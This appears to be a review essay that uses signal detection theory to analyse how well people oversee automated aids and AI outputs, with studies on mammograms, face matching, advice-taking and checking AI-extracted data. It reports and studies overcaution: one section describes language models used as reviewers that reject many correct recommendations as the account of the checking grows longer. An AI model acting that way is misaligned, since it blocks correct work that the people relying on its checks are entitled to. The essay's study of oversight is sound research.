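In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) tested whether people use an aid inefficiently because of how it presents its answers. The aid expressed its evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words arranged in space. The aid improved discrimination, but people still used it very inefficiently with every format.

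The problem also occurs in tasks more realistic than judging coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain people could be about what the target looked like, and how often a knife appeared. Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the coin-tossing rule, the least efficient of those tested, so the loss was larger than with the dots.

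People may make better use of each other than of automated aids. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people working with an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This makes it less likely that people use aids inefficiently because combining two opinions is difficult in general.

### Telling people which way the aid errs

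An aid can make different kinds of mistakes while its d′ stays the same. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. The participants came from the Dalhousie University community and were not sonar operators. In two blocks of 100 images, they had help from an automated target recognition system, which marks objects that look like mines.

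The system had a d′ of about 2 and was right 83% of the time in both blocks. On its cautious setting, it missed 11 of the 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms on the 50 images without one. On its eager setting, it missed 5 mines and raised 12 false alarms. Only one of the two groups learned which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

| | c with the cautious setting | c with the eager setting |
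|---|---|---|
| Participants told about the setting | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Participants not told | 1.12 | 1.01 |

Here a positive c is a lean toward "no mine". Among those who were not told, the eager setting lowered c by 0.11, a significant change. Among those who were told, c hardly moved. (The paper calls this measure β but computes it with the formula for c. The values are high partly because a hit required a click close to the mine, so a participant who saw a mine but clicked elsewhere was not credited with finding it.)

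Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed participants relied too heavily on the system and so took on its bias. But these participants may not have changed their thresholds at all. For a person with a d′ of 2 who keeps thresholds of ∓0.6 throughout, c would fall by 0.19 because the eager system gives more alarms. Copying the system would lower c by 0.49. With the best thresholds for each setting, c would fall by only 0.05, because the person would give less weight to the eager system's alarms and more to the absence of an alarm. The informed group's c could have stayed steady because they used the information well or because they ignored the system. Telling them about the setting raised their trust in the system, which makes it less likely that they ignored it.

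The information made no significant difference to d′. With the eager setting, d′ was significantly lower than in the second unaided block. Accuracy was 84% in that block, 81% with the cautious setting and 82% with the eager one. If the person's mistakes and the aid's were independent, someone who could reach 84% alone should have reached about 90% with either setting. So knowing which way the aid erred may have helped people avoid its bias, but it didn't help them combine its evidence with their own.

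### Prompts on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software draws a box around an area of a scan that may contain a cancer. The box can be in the wrong place even when the patient has cancer. Kunar tested these boxes in two experiments, each with 20 people from a university participant pool who had no training in reading mammograms. They saw examples of the cancers, practised, and then judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition without feedback.

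A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer, which Kunar had pasted into an image of a healthy breast. The prompts fell as follows:

| | Prompt on the cancer | Prompt elsewhere | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images with a cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 images without | – | 225 | 675 |

Four out of five prompts were therefore in the wrong place, but 97% of the images without a prompt were healthy. A cancer was about nine times as likely on an image with a prompt as on one without, so it made sense to say "cancer" more readily when there was a prompt.

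People missed the fewest cancers when the prompt marked the cancer, more when it marked somewhere else, and the most when there was no prompt. They also raised more false alarms on healthy images that had a prompt than on those without one. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell cancer from healthy tissue, was highest with correct prompts, lower with no prompt, and lowest with incorrect prompts. The criterion (c), which is higher when people lean toward answering "no cancer", was highest with no prompt, lower with incorrect prompts, and lowest with correct prompts. Kunar concluded that correct prompts made people both better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and more willing to report cancer.

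This comparison sorts the images by whether the software was right, so a bias toward agreeing with the software can look like a change in d′. But a lower threshold for the whole image can't fully explain the result. If a prompt only made people readier to say "cancer" about the image, they would miss equally many cancers whether the box was in the right place or the wrong one.

A lower threshold at the marked spot can by itself explain the pattern. For example, a reader might examine about 100 spots on each mammogram and answer "cancer" if the evidence at any spot exceeds the threshold for that spot. Suppose the evidence is on average 2.5 standard deviations stronger at a cancerous spot than at a healthy one. If the threshold at unmarked spots is 2.75 standard deviations above the healthy average, the reader detects 40% of cancers there and raises a false alarm on about a quarter of healthy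 images. If the threshold at a marked spot is only 1.5, the reader detects 84% of cancers there and raises a false alarm at 7% of healthy spots.

| Prompt | Cancers missed | False alarms on healthy images | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 12% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
| None | 45% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Elsewhere | 42% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The first and last rows use the false alarms on healthy images with a prompt. Using the false alarms on healthy images without a prompt in the first row would give a d′ of 1.85 and a c of −0.25, and the order would be the same. The misses, false alarms, d′ and c all follow the order that Kunar found, even though the reader's ability to tell a cancerous spot from a healthy one never changed. The slight advantage of a misplaced prompt over no prompt also appears, because the reader sometimes answers "cancer" in response to the healthy spot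 in the box and gets credit for a cancer elsewhere.

The prompts may have changed more than the threshold. A box may also draw the eye to a place that the reader would never have looked at, which would give the reader more evidence. Kunar recommends that future experiments have people click on the cancer, which would at least exclude lucky guesses.

When people first judged each mammogram without prompts and then always saw them, they missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared with the image. False alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit of judging first came from cases where the prompt was misplaced. When the prompt was on the cancer, people missed more cancers if they had judged first (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first opinion.

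Kunar found no overall difference in d′ between the two arrangements, only a lower c when the prompts came second. Kunar acknowledges that this is puzzling, because a lower c should also have produced more false alarms. With only 20 people and 20 misplaced prompts on cancers in each condition, the advantage needs to be tested in a larger study before a hospital relies on it.

When people could choose whether to see the prompts, they asked for them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% with automatic prompts, but raised far fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Many seem to have hurried. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in this experiment because they fell outside the time limits, and noted that many had come within a fifth of a second. In the other experiment, where participants had been told to take their time, the figure was about 1%.

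### Labels on pairs of faces

Passport officers and police may use software that judges whether two photographs show the same person, with a human making the final decision. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of the pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left 20% unresolved. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the experimenters told them to ignore the labels.

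Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about each pair, which they believed had come from a computer or from another person. A "same person" decision raised the ratings regardless of its supposed source. A signal detection analysis showed that the decisions shifted the volunteers' criterion but did not change d′, their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

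Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, based their labels on similarity scores from a real facial recognition system. People were more accurate with the system's help, but across five experiments they were consistently less accurate than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data and found that performance came closest to the least efficient rules they tested, as in the experiments with dots and luggage.

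These results are compatible with those of Howard and colleagues, because labels that move only the threshold still raise case-coded d′ when the labels are usually right.

Labels have more influence when faces are hard to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger effect when the faces were masked. Time pressure also makes people rely more on the system. This may be sensible, since people should rely more on a system when their own d′ is lower, although a mask may also make the system less accurate.

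Border officers rarely meet impostors, and people working unaided tend to miss rare targets. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that a recognition system can help people detect them but can also bias its users.

### Too little trust or too much?

People seem to trust an aid too little in the experiments with dots and luggage, and too much in those with mammograms and face labels. Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers compared. In the dot and luggage experiments, they compared people with the best possible user of the aid, while in the others they compared cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong.

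Anyone who uses an aid at all will do worse when it is wrong. Take a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone, and give them the 93% accurate aid from the dot experiments:

| | Right answers when the aid is right | Right answers when the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 84% |
| Thresholds of ∓0.57, the average in the dot experiments | 94% | 67% |
| Best thresholds | 99% | 38% |

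By the second comparison, the typical participant in the dot experiments also looks biased toward the aid, and the best possible user looks the most biased. A drop in accuracy on the aid's mistakes is therefore not enough to show overreliance. Researchers must also show that people would have been more accurate, or done less harm, if they had relied on the aid less. Fysh and Bindemann's participants were told to ignore the labels but didn't. However, three quarters of the "same" and "different" labels were right, so following them to some degree could have improved accuracy.

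Some of the contrast may be real. If people lean toward any aid by roughly the same moderate amount, they will trust good aids too little and poor ones too much. For a person with a d′ of 2, thresholds of ∓0.6 are ideal with an aid that is right about 77% of the time. The aids in the dot and luggage experiments were right much more often than that, while four fifths of Kunar's prompts were in the wrong place. The study with aids of 60%, 85% and 96% fits this explanation reasonably well, since leaning slightly too far toward the 60% aid would have reduced performance too little to notice.

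The form of the advice probably matters too. A coloured box on a scan is harder to overlook than a word on a screen, and it shows the reader where to look as well as what to answer. Readers may also take the lack of a box as a sign that the search is over. Instructions and feedback explain less, because people relied too little on the aid in the dot task even though they knew how accurate it was and learned the right answer after every image.

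Comparisons with an ideal user of the aid might come out differently if misses and false alarms were not treated as equally serious. In the third dot experiment, participants lost five points for either mistake, but missing a cancer or a mine is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. None of the comparisons described here allowed for such a difference.

The participants in the dot, mine and mammogram experiments were not professionals, and Howard and colleagues used volunteers. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to notice the system's errors more quickly than novices do, and Kunar thinks that experienced radiologists may be more willing to dismiss a bad prompt. Both suggestions are plausible, but these experiments did not test them. Kunar also cites studies of clinical practice in which prompts did little to improve cancer detection. In another study she cites,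 by Hupse and colleagues, trained readers made limited use of prompts they had to ask for, as the students did.

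## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI outputs

The experiments with dots, luggage and mammograms tested how well people found a target with help from an aid that sometimes made mistakes. Other experiments directly measure what people do with an AI's answer. Few of them report d′ and c for detecting the AI's errors, but several report rates from which both can be calculated.

### Sticking with a first answer

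Berger and colleagues reanalysed the largest collection, which covers 41,809 choices by 1,229 people in ten datasets. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two datasets, and endoscopists classified growths in colonoscopy videos in two more. In the other six, people recruited online judged deepfake videos, news headlines, reviews or an offender's risk of rearrest.

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In error coding, H is therefore 0.80 and F is 0.66, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a c of −0.63. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they were strongly biased toward rejecting advice that contradicted them. The pattern held in every dataset, including those with medical specialists.

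Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with an alternative, the "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. They simulated the tree by pairing up the answers of people who had worked without advice. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They say advice did worse because people discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and take too little advice.

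Their average rates allow a comparison of the two arrangements.

| Who settles the disagreement | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d′ | c | Settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 | 52% |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 47% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Always the AI | 0% | 0% | 0 | – | 62% |

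The second person discriminates barely better than the first. On these averages, nearly all of the tree's advantage comes from a difference in criterion, presumably because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. Following the AI in every disagreement would have worked just as well.

Poor discrimination still limits what advice can achieve. With a d′ of 0.43, even the best criterion, about 1.1, would settle only 63% of the disagreements correctly. Whether discrimination or the criterion is the bigger problem varies by task. With book reviews, where people's criterion was already close to neutral, only a large rise in d′ would have let advice match the tree. With fake hotel reviews, taking more of the advice would have been enough.

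Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how much weak and strong performers relied on the AI, even though weak performers have more to gain from it.

### Putting the agreements back

The c of −0.63 covers only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, so it overstates people's scepticism. Berger and colleagues assume that nobody changes an answer the AI has confirmed. On that assumption, the remaining two thirds of cases are acceptances, and we can include them in the calculation.

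| All cases | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before the advice | 57% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Final answers, after the advice | 45% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.52 |

These people approve most of what the AI produces, and seeing the advice moved them about 0.3 further toward approval. It had almost no effect on d′. (The figures are rough, because they combine averages from very different tasks.)

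Wrong AI outputs made up about 23% of all cases. By the same arithmetic, in 10% of all cases the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, and in fewer than 3% the person started out right but switched to the AI's wrong answer. About four in five misses were therefore shared errors, which more confidence in one's own judgment would not have prevented.

Six of the ten datasets included each person's answers both with and without advice. In the other four, which covered headlines and the three kinds of review, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people adopted it by comparing the two groups. For example, if 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI about a review and 25% of the advised group did, they divided the 15-point difference by 40 to get an adoption rate of 37.5%.

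Berger and colleagues scored adoption as zero when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, even though there was nothing left to adopt. Such agreement is most likely on easy cases that the AI gets right, so this scoring makes people look more stubborn and less discerning than they are. If a tenth of the cases with correct advice were like this, a true adoption rate of 38% would be measured as 34%. Berger and colleagues also scored adoption as zero when the advised group moved away from the AI's answer. This raises the average because it removes chance variation in one direction only, so the net bias could be upward or downward.

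A different problem with the headline data is that most of the AI outputs counted as wrong made no claim that anyone could reject. ChatGPT had checked 20 true and 20 false headlines and was "unsure" about 13 of the true ones. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as a wrong answer, which accounts for at least 13 of the AI's 19 "wrong" outputs.

### Explanations and a stated accuracy

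Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c when reviewers received explanations, although explanations ought to raise d′ by giving reviewers more to check. Four of the ten datasets included conditions with explanations. These 16 conditions covered another 50,390 choices by 1,423 people. In one of the skin cancer studies, dermatologists first saw the AI's diagnosis alone and then saw it again with written reasons and the relevant parts of the image marked. The explanations did not make them more accurate, even though they were looking at the same lesions for the third time.

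"Explanation" here refers to several kinds of help. In three of the seven hotel-review conditions, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no output to accept or reject.

Telling people how accurate the AI was seems to have helped more. People working alone were right about 51% of the hotel reviews, which is close to chance, while the AI was right about 87%. The confirmation tree beat ordinary advice by 6.7 percentage points on this task, but lost by 6.0 points to advice that came with the accuracy figure. The tree used the same unaided answers in both comparisons, so the figure apparently raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points. People couldn't tell from the figure which of the AI's answers were wrong, but it gave them a reason to accept nearly all of them, as a reviewer with a d′ near zero should when the AI is this accurate.

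### Telling people to be sceptical

Warnings that an AI can make mistakes have the opposite effect. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University, tested such a warning on 131 people in four experiments. Participants first classified 216 images alone, either sorting abstract shapes into two types or judging whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. In a second session, they repeated the task with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first and last thirds of the session. In the middle third, its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%.

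All participants learned beforehand that the AI was good but fallible. One group also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The study reports the change in d′ for the images from the first session. As in the radiologist examples, half the difference between the values for right and wrong advice gives the gap between a person's two thresholds.

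| | Change in d′ with right advice | Change in d′ with wrong advice | Implied gap between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | +1.5 | −0.68 | 1.09 |
| Sceptical instructions | +1.4 | −0.64 | 1.02 |

The warning hardly changed the thresholds. Warned people lost slightly less by following wrong advice, but they also gained slightly less from right advice. Overall, advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the unwarned group. The warning seemed to help in only one of the four experiments.

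The study defines appropriate reliance as a gain from right advice with no loss from wrong advice. Under the contingent criterion model, people cannot achieve this by changing their thresholds alone, because a narrower gap between the thresholds reduces the gain and the loss by the same amount. They would need better evidence about the images, which a warning does not supply.

The participants' lean was also almost the same as in the dot experiments, since a gap of 1.09 means thresholds of about ∓0.55. If they kept those thresholds throughout, that would roughly explain how their performance changed during the session. Someone whose own d′ was 1.2 would score about 2.0 with advice that was 90% accurate and 1.2 with advice that was 60% accurate. The participants scored 2.0 in the first third, 1.3 to 1.4 in the second and 2.0 in the last. They reported less trust in the AI once its advice got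 worse, but there is little sign in these scores that they acted on that distrust.

A single warning at the start may be too weak. The study cites another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce overreliance.

### A hidden bias?

Benk and Miller argue that recommendations can bias people even when accuracy and d′ show no significant change. In their word-theme experiment, the response criterion c fell by 0.34 in the group given a recommendation with an explanation, by 0.19 in the group given only a recommendation, and by 0.21 in the group given a recommendation and the chance to explore other interpretations. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took longer over each decision than those given only a recommendation (48.5 seconds versus 28.9).

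Benk and Miller call this "hidden bias", but the bias was largest without the AI, at a c of 1.16, and recommendations brought people closer to neutral. If half the sets contain a theme, a person with a d′ of 1 is right 60% of the time at a c of 1.16 and 64% of the time at 0.82. The higher threshold would be better only if wrongly reporting a theme were about three times as bad as missing one. Benk and Miller have forensic investigations in mind, where a false accusation may well be that bad, but a word puzzle doesn't call for such caution.

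The measurements are also coarse. Each participant judged ten sets with feedback in a training phase and ten more without it in a test phase. Suppose five of the ten contain a theme, and someone finds two of them and raises no false alarms. With the log-linear correction, this person's c is 0.80. One more "theme" answer lowers it by 0.21 if the answer is right and by 0.35 if it is wrong. The reported shifts are therefore small changes in behaviour, equivalent to about one extra "theme" answer in ten, though they can still be statistically reliable with around 58 people in each group.

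The baseline may also depend on how the analyst corrects rates of 0 and 1. If the analyst replaces a false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.01, the same person's criterion c is 1.29 instead of 0.80. Benk and Miller do not say how they handled such rates.

Because the study uses case coding, a lower c does not show that people became worse overseers. Recoding the data would help only a little. The AI was right 70% of the time, so it made about three mistakes in ten sets, and every group saw the same mistakes. The experiment therefore contains about six different errors, too few to say much about how people detect errors in general.

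Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but their c did not differ. However, their participants were lay people, and the comparison doesn't show whether knowledge protects people. That would require testing whether recommendations shift c less among those who know more.

The best evidence that recommendations influenced people's answers is probably the change in c between training and test. It fell in the groups given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not among unaided participants or those who only explored the evidence. Recommendations do seem to have made people readier to answer "theme". Whether that did any harm depends on how serious each of the two mistakes is, which we can't determine from a word puzzle.

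### Checking what an AI has extracted

Many offices use AI to copy information out of documents, and someone then compares the result with the original. This task is almost purely error detection. In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 187 people, mostly students, to check 50 details that an AI had taken from five CVs. The participants accepted each detail or marked it as wrong. Some participants received 20 wrong details, and others received five.

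People caught 94% of the errors when there were 20 and 88% when there were five. This resembles the effect of rare targets in visual search, but the study measured performance by hit rate alone, so two explanations are possible. If d′ was the same in both groups, c was about 0.38 higher with five errors, and the false-alarm rate must also have been lower (2% instead of 5%, for example). If the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, d′ was 0.38 lower with five errors and c only 0.19 higher.

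Some participants saw coloured links between each detail and its place in the CV, along with the AI's certainty about it. They caught 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for the rest. The display was unusually helpful, however, because it showed low certainty only for details that were wrong. A real system will assign high certainty to some of its errors and low certainty to many correct details. Showing a few details at a time made no significant difference overall, but when only five details were wrong, people caught 91% of them in small batches and 84% when everything appeared at once.

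Braun, Greve and colleagues ran two further online experiments on extracted information in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023). The first varied what people learned before checking, and the second varied how the screen presented the information during the task. Both changes significantly affected error detection. A clearer screen may mainly raise d′. Advance information may move the criterion, but it could also raise d′ by teaching people where to look.

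A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. Beck, Eckman and colleagues varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether people had to correct the figures they flagged as wrong. Requiring a correction made people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect reviewers to reject fewer outputs when they have to correct the ones they reject. Suppose Reviewer A considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and the work of correcting an output a fifth as bad as either. Measured in misses, the benefit of rejecting a wrong output then falls from 1 to 0.8, and the harm of rejecting a right one rises from 1 to 1.2. The ratio of harm to benefit rises from 1 to 1.5, which raises A's best criterion by ln(1.5)/1.64,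 or about 0.25. If A's criterion rose by that much, A would catch 40% of the errors instead of 50% and reject 3% of the right outputs instead of 5%. A manager who saw fewer rejections might conclude that the AI had improved.

People's existing attitude toward AI was the strongest predictor of error detection in this experiment. This could be because some people were more willing to flag figures, not because they were better at telling wrong figures from correct ones. Someone who distrusts AI and flags more figures will catch more errors at the same d′, but will also flag more correct figures.

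### When the reviewers are language models

The five language models tested by Chen and colleagues had the opposite trouble, rejecting more correct restaurant recommendations as the account of the checking grew longer. The study covers 4,551 judgments on 19 tasks. These are the combined results for all five models when the customer reviews they saw did not name the restaurant:

| Account of the checking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
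|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models discriminated as well as before and that only the criterion moved. That may be right, but with hit rates this close to 100%, d′ depends on a handful of judgments. Each row includes about 285 wrong recommendations. The models missed four of them when there was no account and none when the account was detailed. After the log-linear correction, the hit rate rises from 98.4% to 99.8%, which raises z(H) by 0.77. False alarms rise much more, from 39% to 60%, but this raises z(F) by only 0.53. So d′ goes up, even though the models rejected far more correct work and caught almost no extra errors.

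If the models had still missed four errors with the detailed account, d′ would have fallen to 1.90, and c would have dropped by 0.27 instead of 0.65. A reader would have concluded that the models had become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The shift in criterion is still the better explanation. If d′ had stayed at 2.4 and only c had moved, we would expect about one miss with the detailed account, which is closer to the actual zero than four is. But each model judged every task three times, so the four original misses may come from just one or two tasks. Measuring d′ properly would require errors that the models sometimes miss. In this study, the review that exposed the error was always visible, and Chen and colleagues suggest hiding it better next time. The false-alarm rate is a safer guide here because it is far from both 0 and 100%.

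Part of the rise in rejections occurred because the reviews didn't name the restaurants. About 60% of the reasons the models gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that a review didn't identify the restaurant it described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and, with the longest account, cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three most susceptible models. Those models' false alarms still rose as the account grew more detailed. The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed little.

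Alibaba's Qwen3, the worst performer, was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (an average of 94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so its confidence ratings would not have revealed its poor performance.

No people judged these recommendations, so the results are not evidence that a detailed account makes human reviewers more suspicious. It might just as well reassure them.

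Chen and colleagues also calculate that when half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worth the extra suspicion only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Few organisations would use a system with that many errors. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong and the models' miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad.

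## Detecting unfair outputs

A reviewer who doubts an emissions figure extracted by an AI can check it against the company's report. Unfair outputs are harder to score, because two people can agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether the decision was fair. Langer and colleagues consider signal detection theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. A reviewer's rejection of an output as unfair, however, can be counted as a hit or a false alarm only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

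### Choosing a standard

Some standards apply to single decisions. A merit standard compares the decision with what the person deserves under a rule. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions, and counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) contrasts these two with group standards, which compare averages across groups and so don't account for random mistakes about individuals.

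Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe three common group standards:

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets the favourable decision.
- Equality of opportunity: the same share of each group's qualified members gets it.
- Equalised odds: the same share of the qualified gets it in each group, and so does the same share of the unqualified.

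Philosophers disagree about which group standards matter. Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, considers the conflict between equal error rates and calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Loi argues that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so a conclusion drawn from a convincing example in one field may not hold in another. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against requiring equal false positive rates, because a higher rate in one group does not by itself give its members a reason to wish they belonged to the other group, and so gives them no grounds for complaint.

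The law doesn't always give testers a usable standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical hiring system whose provider tests for unfairness using minimum selection rates for minority groups. The person overseeing the system would not have to follow those rates, but would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. A tester would therefore struggle to show that the overseer had decided wrongly.

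Asking the people involved may not settle which outputs are unfair. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), participants understood questions about group standards in different ways. One called a low-risk prediction unfair only because she thought it was wrong, without comparing it with any other case. In *Utility on the brain* (2025), a study about an employment agency that allocates job coaching, people chose different fairness measures with ethical guidance than without it.

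An office therefore has to choose a standard, write it down and explain it to its reviewers before they start. If more than one standard is defensible, it can score the same decisions under each, just as it can try several cutoffs for errors of degree.

### One record, two standards

Suppose a bank's program grants or refuses 1,000 loans, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each decision. By one standard, a decision is unfair if it breaks the bank's lending rule. By another, it is unfair if the program would have decided differently had the applicant been of the other sex. The reviewer checks each file against the lending rule and ignores the applicant's sex.

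| Program's decision | Number | Rejected by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule and depends on sex | 40 | 28 |
| Breaks the rule only | 60 | 42 |
| Depends on sex only | 60 | 3 |
| Neither | 840 | 42 |

Each standard makes 100 of the 1,000 decisions unfair, and the reviewer's 115 rejections stay the same.

| Standard | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending rule | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
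| Same decision for either sex | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The reviewer never looked for sex discrimination, but seems under the second standard to have some skill at spotting it and a strong lean toward approval. The d′ of 0.82 comes entirely from the 40 decisions that are unfair under both standards.

The 60 decisions that depend only on sex include women who fell short of the lending rule but would have got the loan if they had been men. Their refusals are right by the first standard and unfair by the second. A reviewer can't detect the problem from such a woman's file alone, however carefully they read it. They would need to see the program's decision on the same file with the sex changed.

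A tester can create such comparisons. Daish and colleagues copied criminal histories from a US dataset so that each one appeared as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They gave the copies different names and ages to break any link between these and the criminal record. A tester checking a program for counterfactual fairness would have to keep the age the same, because otherwise a different decision might be due to age.

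### When only the pattern is unfair

Suppose instead that the bank's program lends to 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. This breaks demographic parity. Lending to any 100 of the 300 refused women would restore it, so no particular refusal can be labeled unfair, and the bank can't calculate a hit rate from decisions on single loans.

The bank could use whole batches of decisions as the cases. The reviewer would accept or reject each of many batches, some from programs that meet the standard and some from programs that break it. Jakob and colleagues suggest a similar design for future experiments, in which people see a decision maker's past decisions and judge whether they depend on gender. A longer record or a bigger gap between men and women would make the evidence stronger.

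The correct answers in such a test have to be based on how the program works, because a fair program can produce lopsided batches. If it lends to half of all men and half of all women, a batch of 20 men and 20 women will still show a gap of at least 20 percentage points about 27% of the time. Each batch also yields only one judgment per reviewer, so a reviewer who checks one batch a month makes twelve judgments a year, far too few to estimate d′ precisely.

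Reviewers can be unfair too. Suppose a reviewer of loan refusals overturns 70% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones for male applicants, but 50% and 2% for women. d′ is about the same (2.17 for men and 2.05 for women), but c is 0.56 for men and 1.03 for women, so women need stronger evidence to get a refusal overturned. In a discussion of judging online posts, *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes how to infer people's thresholds from their error rates in this way. It warns that the estimate will be wrong if the evidence has three separate peaks instead of following the usual bell curves.

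### Flagging biased pay decisions

The pay-decision experiment was one of five online studies by Jakob and colleagues. In the first stage, participants saw employees' scores on three criteria, without names or pictures, and predicted whether a panel of supervisors would grant a raise. They saw the panel's actual decision after each prediction and continued until they got 18 out of 20 consecutive predictions right. Nobody told them the merit rule, which was an average score above 3.5.

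Participants then heard about complaints of bias and that the company wanted them to flag suspect decisions for closer scrutiny. They reviewed 256 close calls, which now showed each employee's name and portrait. The signal is a decision that broke the merit rule, so the figures need no conversion.

The studies varied the panel's mistakes and the task:

- In Study 1, the panel refused half of the women who deserved a raise and gave one to half of the men who didn't.
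- Study 2 repeated this with one group and reversed the sexes for another.
- In Study 3, the panel's mistakes affected men and women equally. There were 96 of them instead of 64.
- In Study 4, the panel assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, so neither decision did more harm than the other.
- In Study 5, participants saw no panel decisions and decided on the raises themselves. The analysis assigned each case a hidden panel decision and counted a disagreement with it as a flag.

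Studies 4 and 5 used the first group from Study 2 for comparison. The last two columns of the table show how much higher c was for raises than for refusals, and for decisions that went against the stereotype (refusing a man or rewarding a woman) than for those that fitted it. For Study 2, these two columns cover only the group whose panel favoured men.

| Study | Participants | d′ | c | Raises vs refusals | Against vs with stereotype |
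|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 | 1.66 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 487 | 1.78 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 487 | 1.74 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 240 | 2.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 (between departments) | 0.02 |
| 5 | 243 | 1.89 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The averages in Study 1 correspond to flagging about 75% of the wrong decisions and 16% of the right ones. With a quarter of the decisions wrong, a criterion (c) of 0.15 is the best choice if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems reasonable for a first screening.

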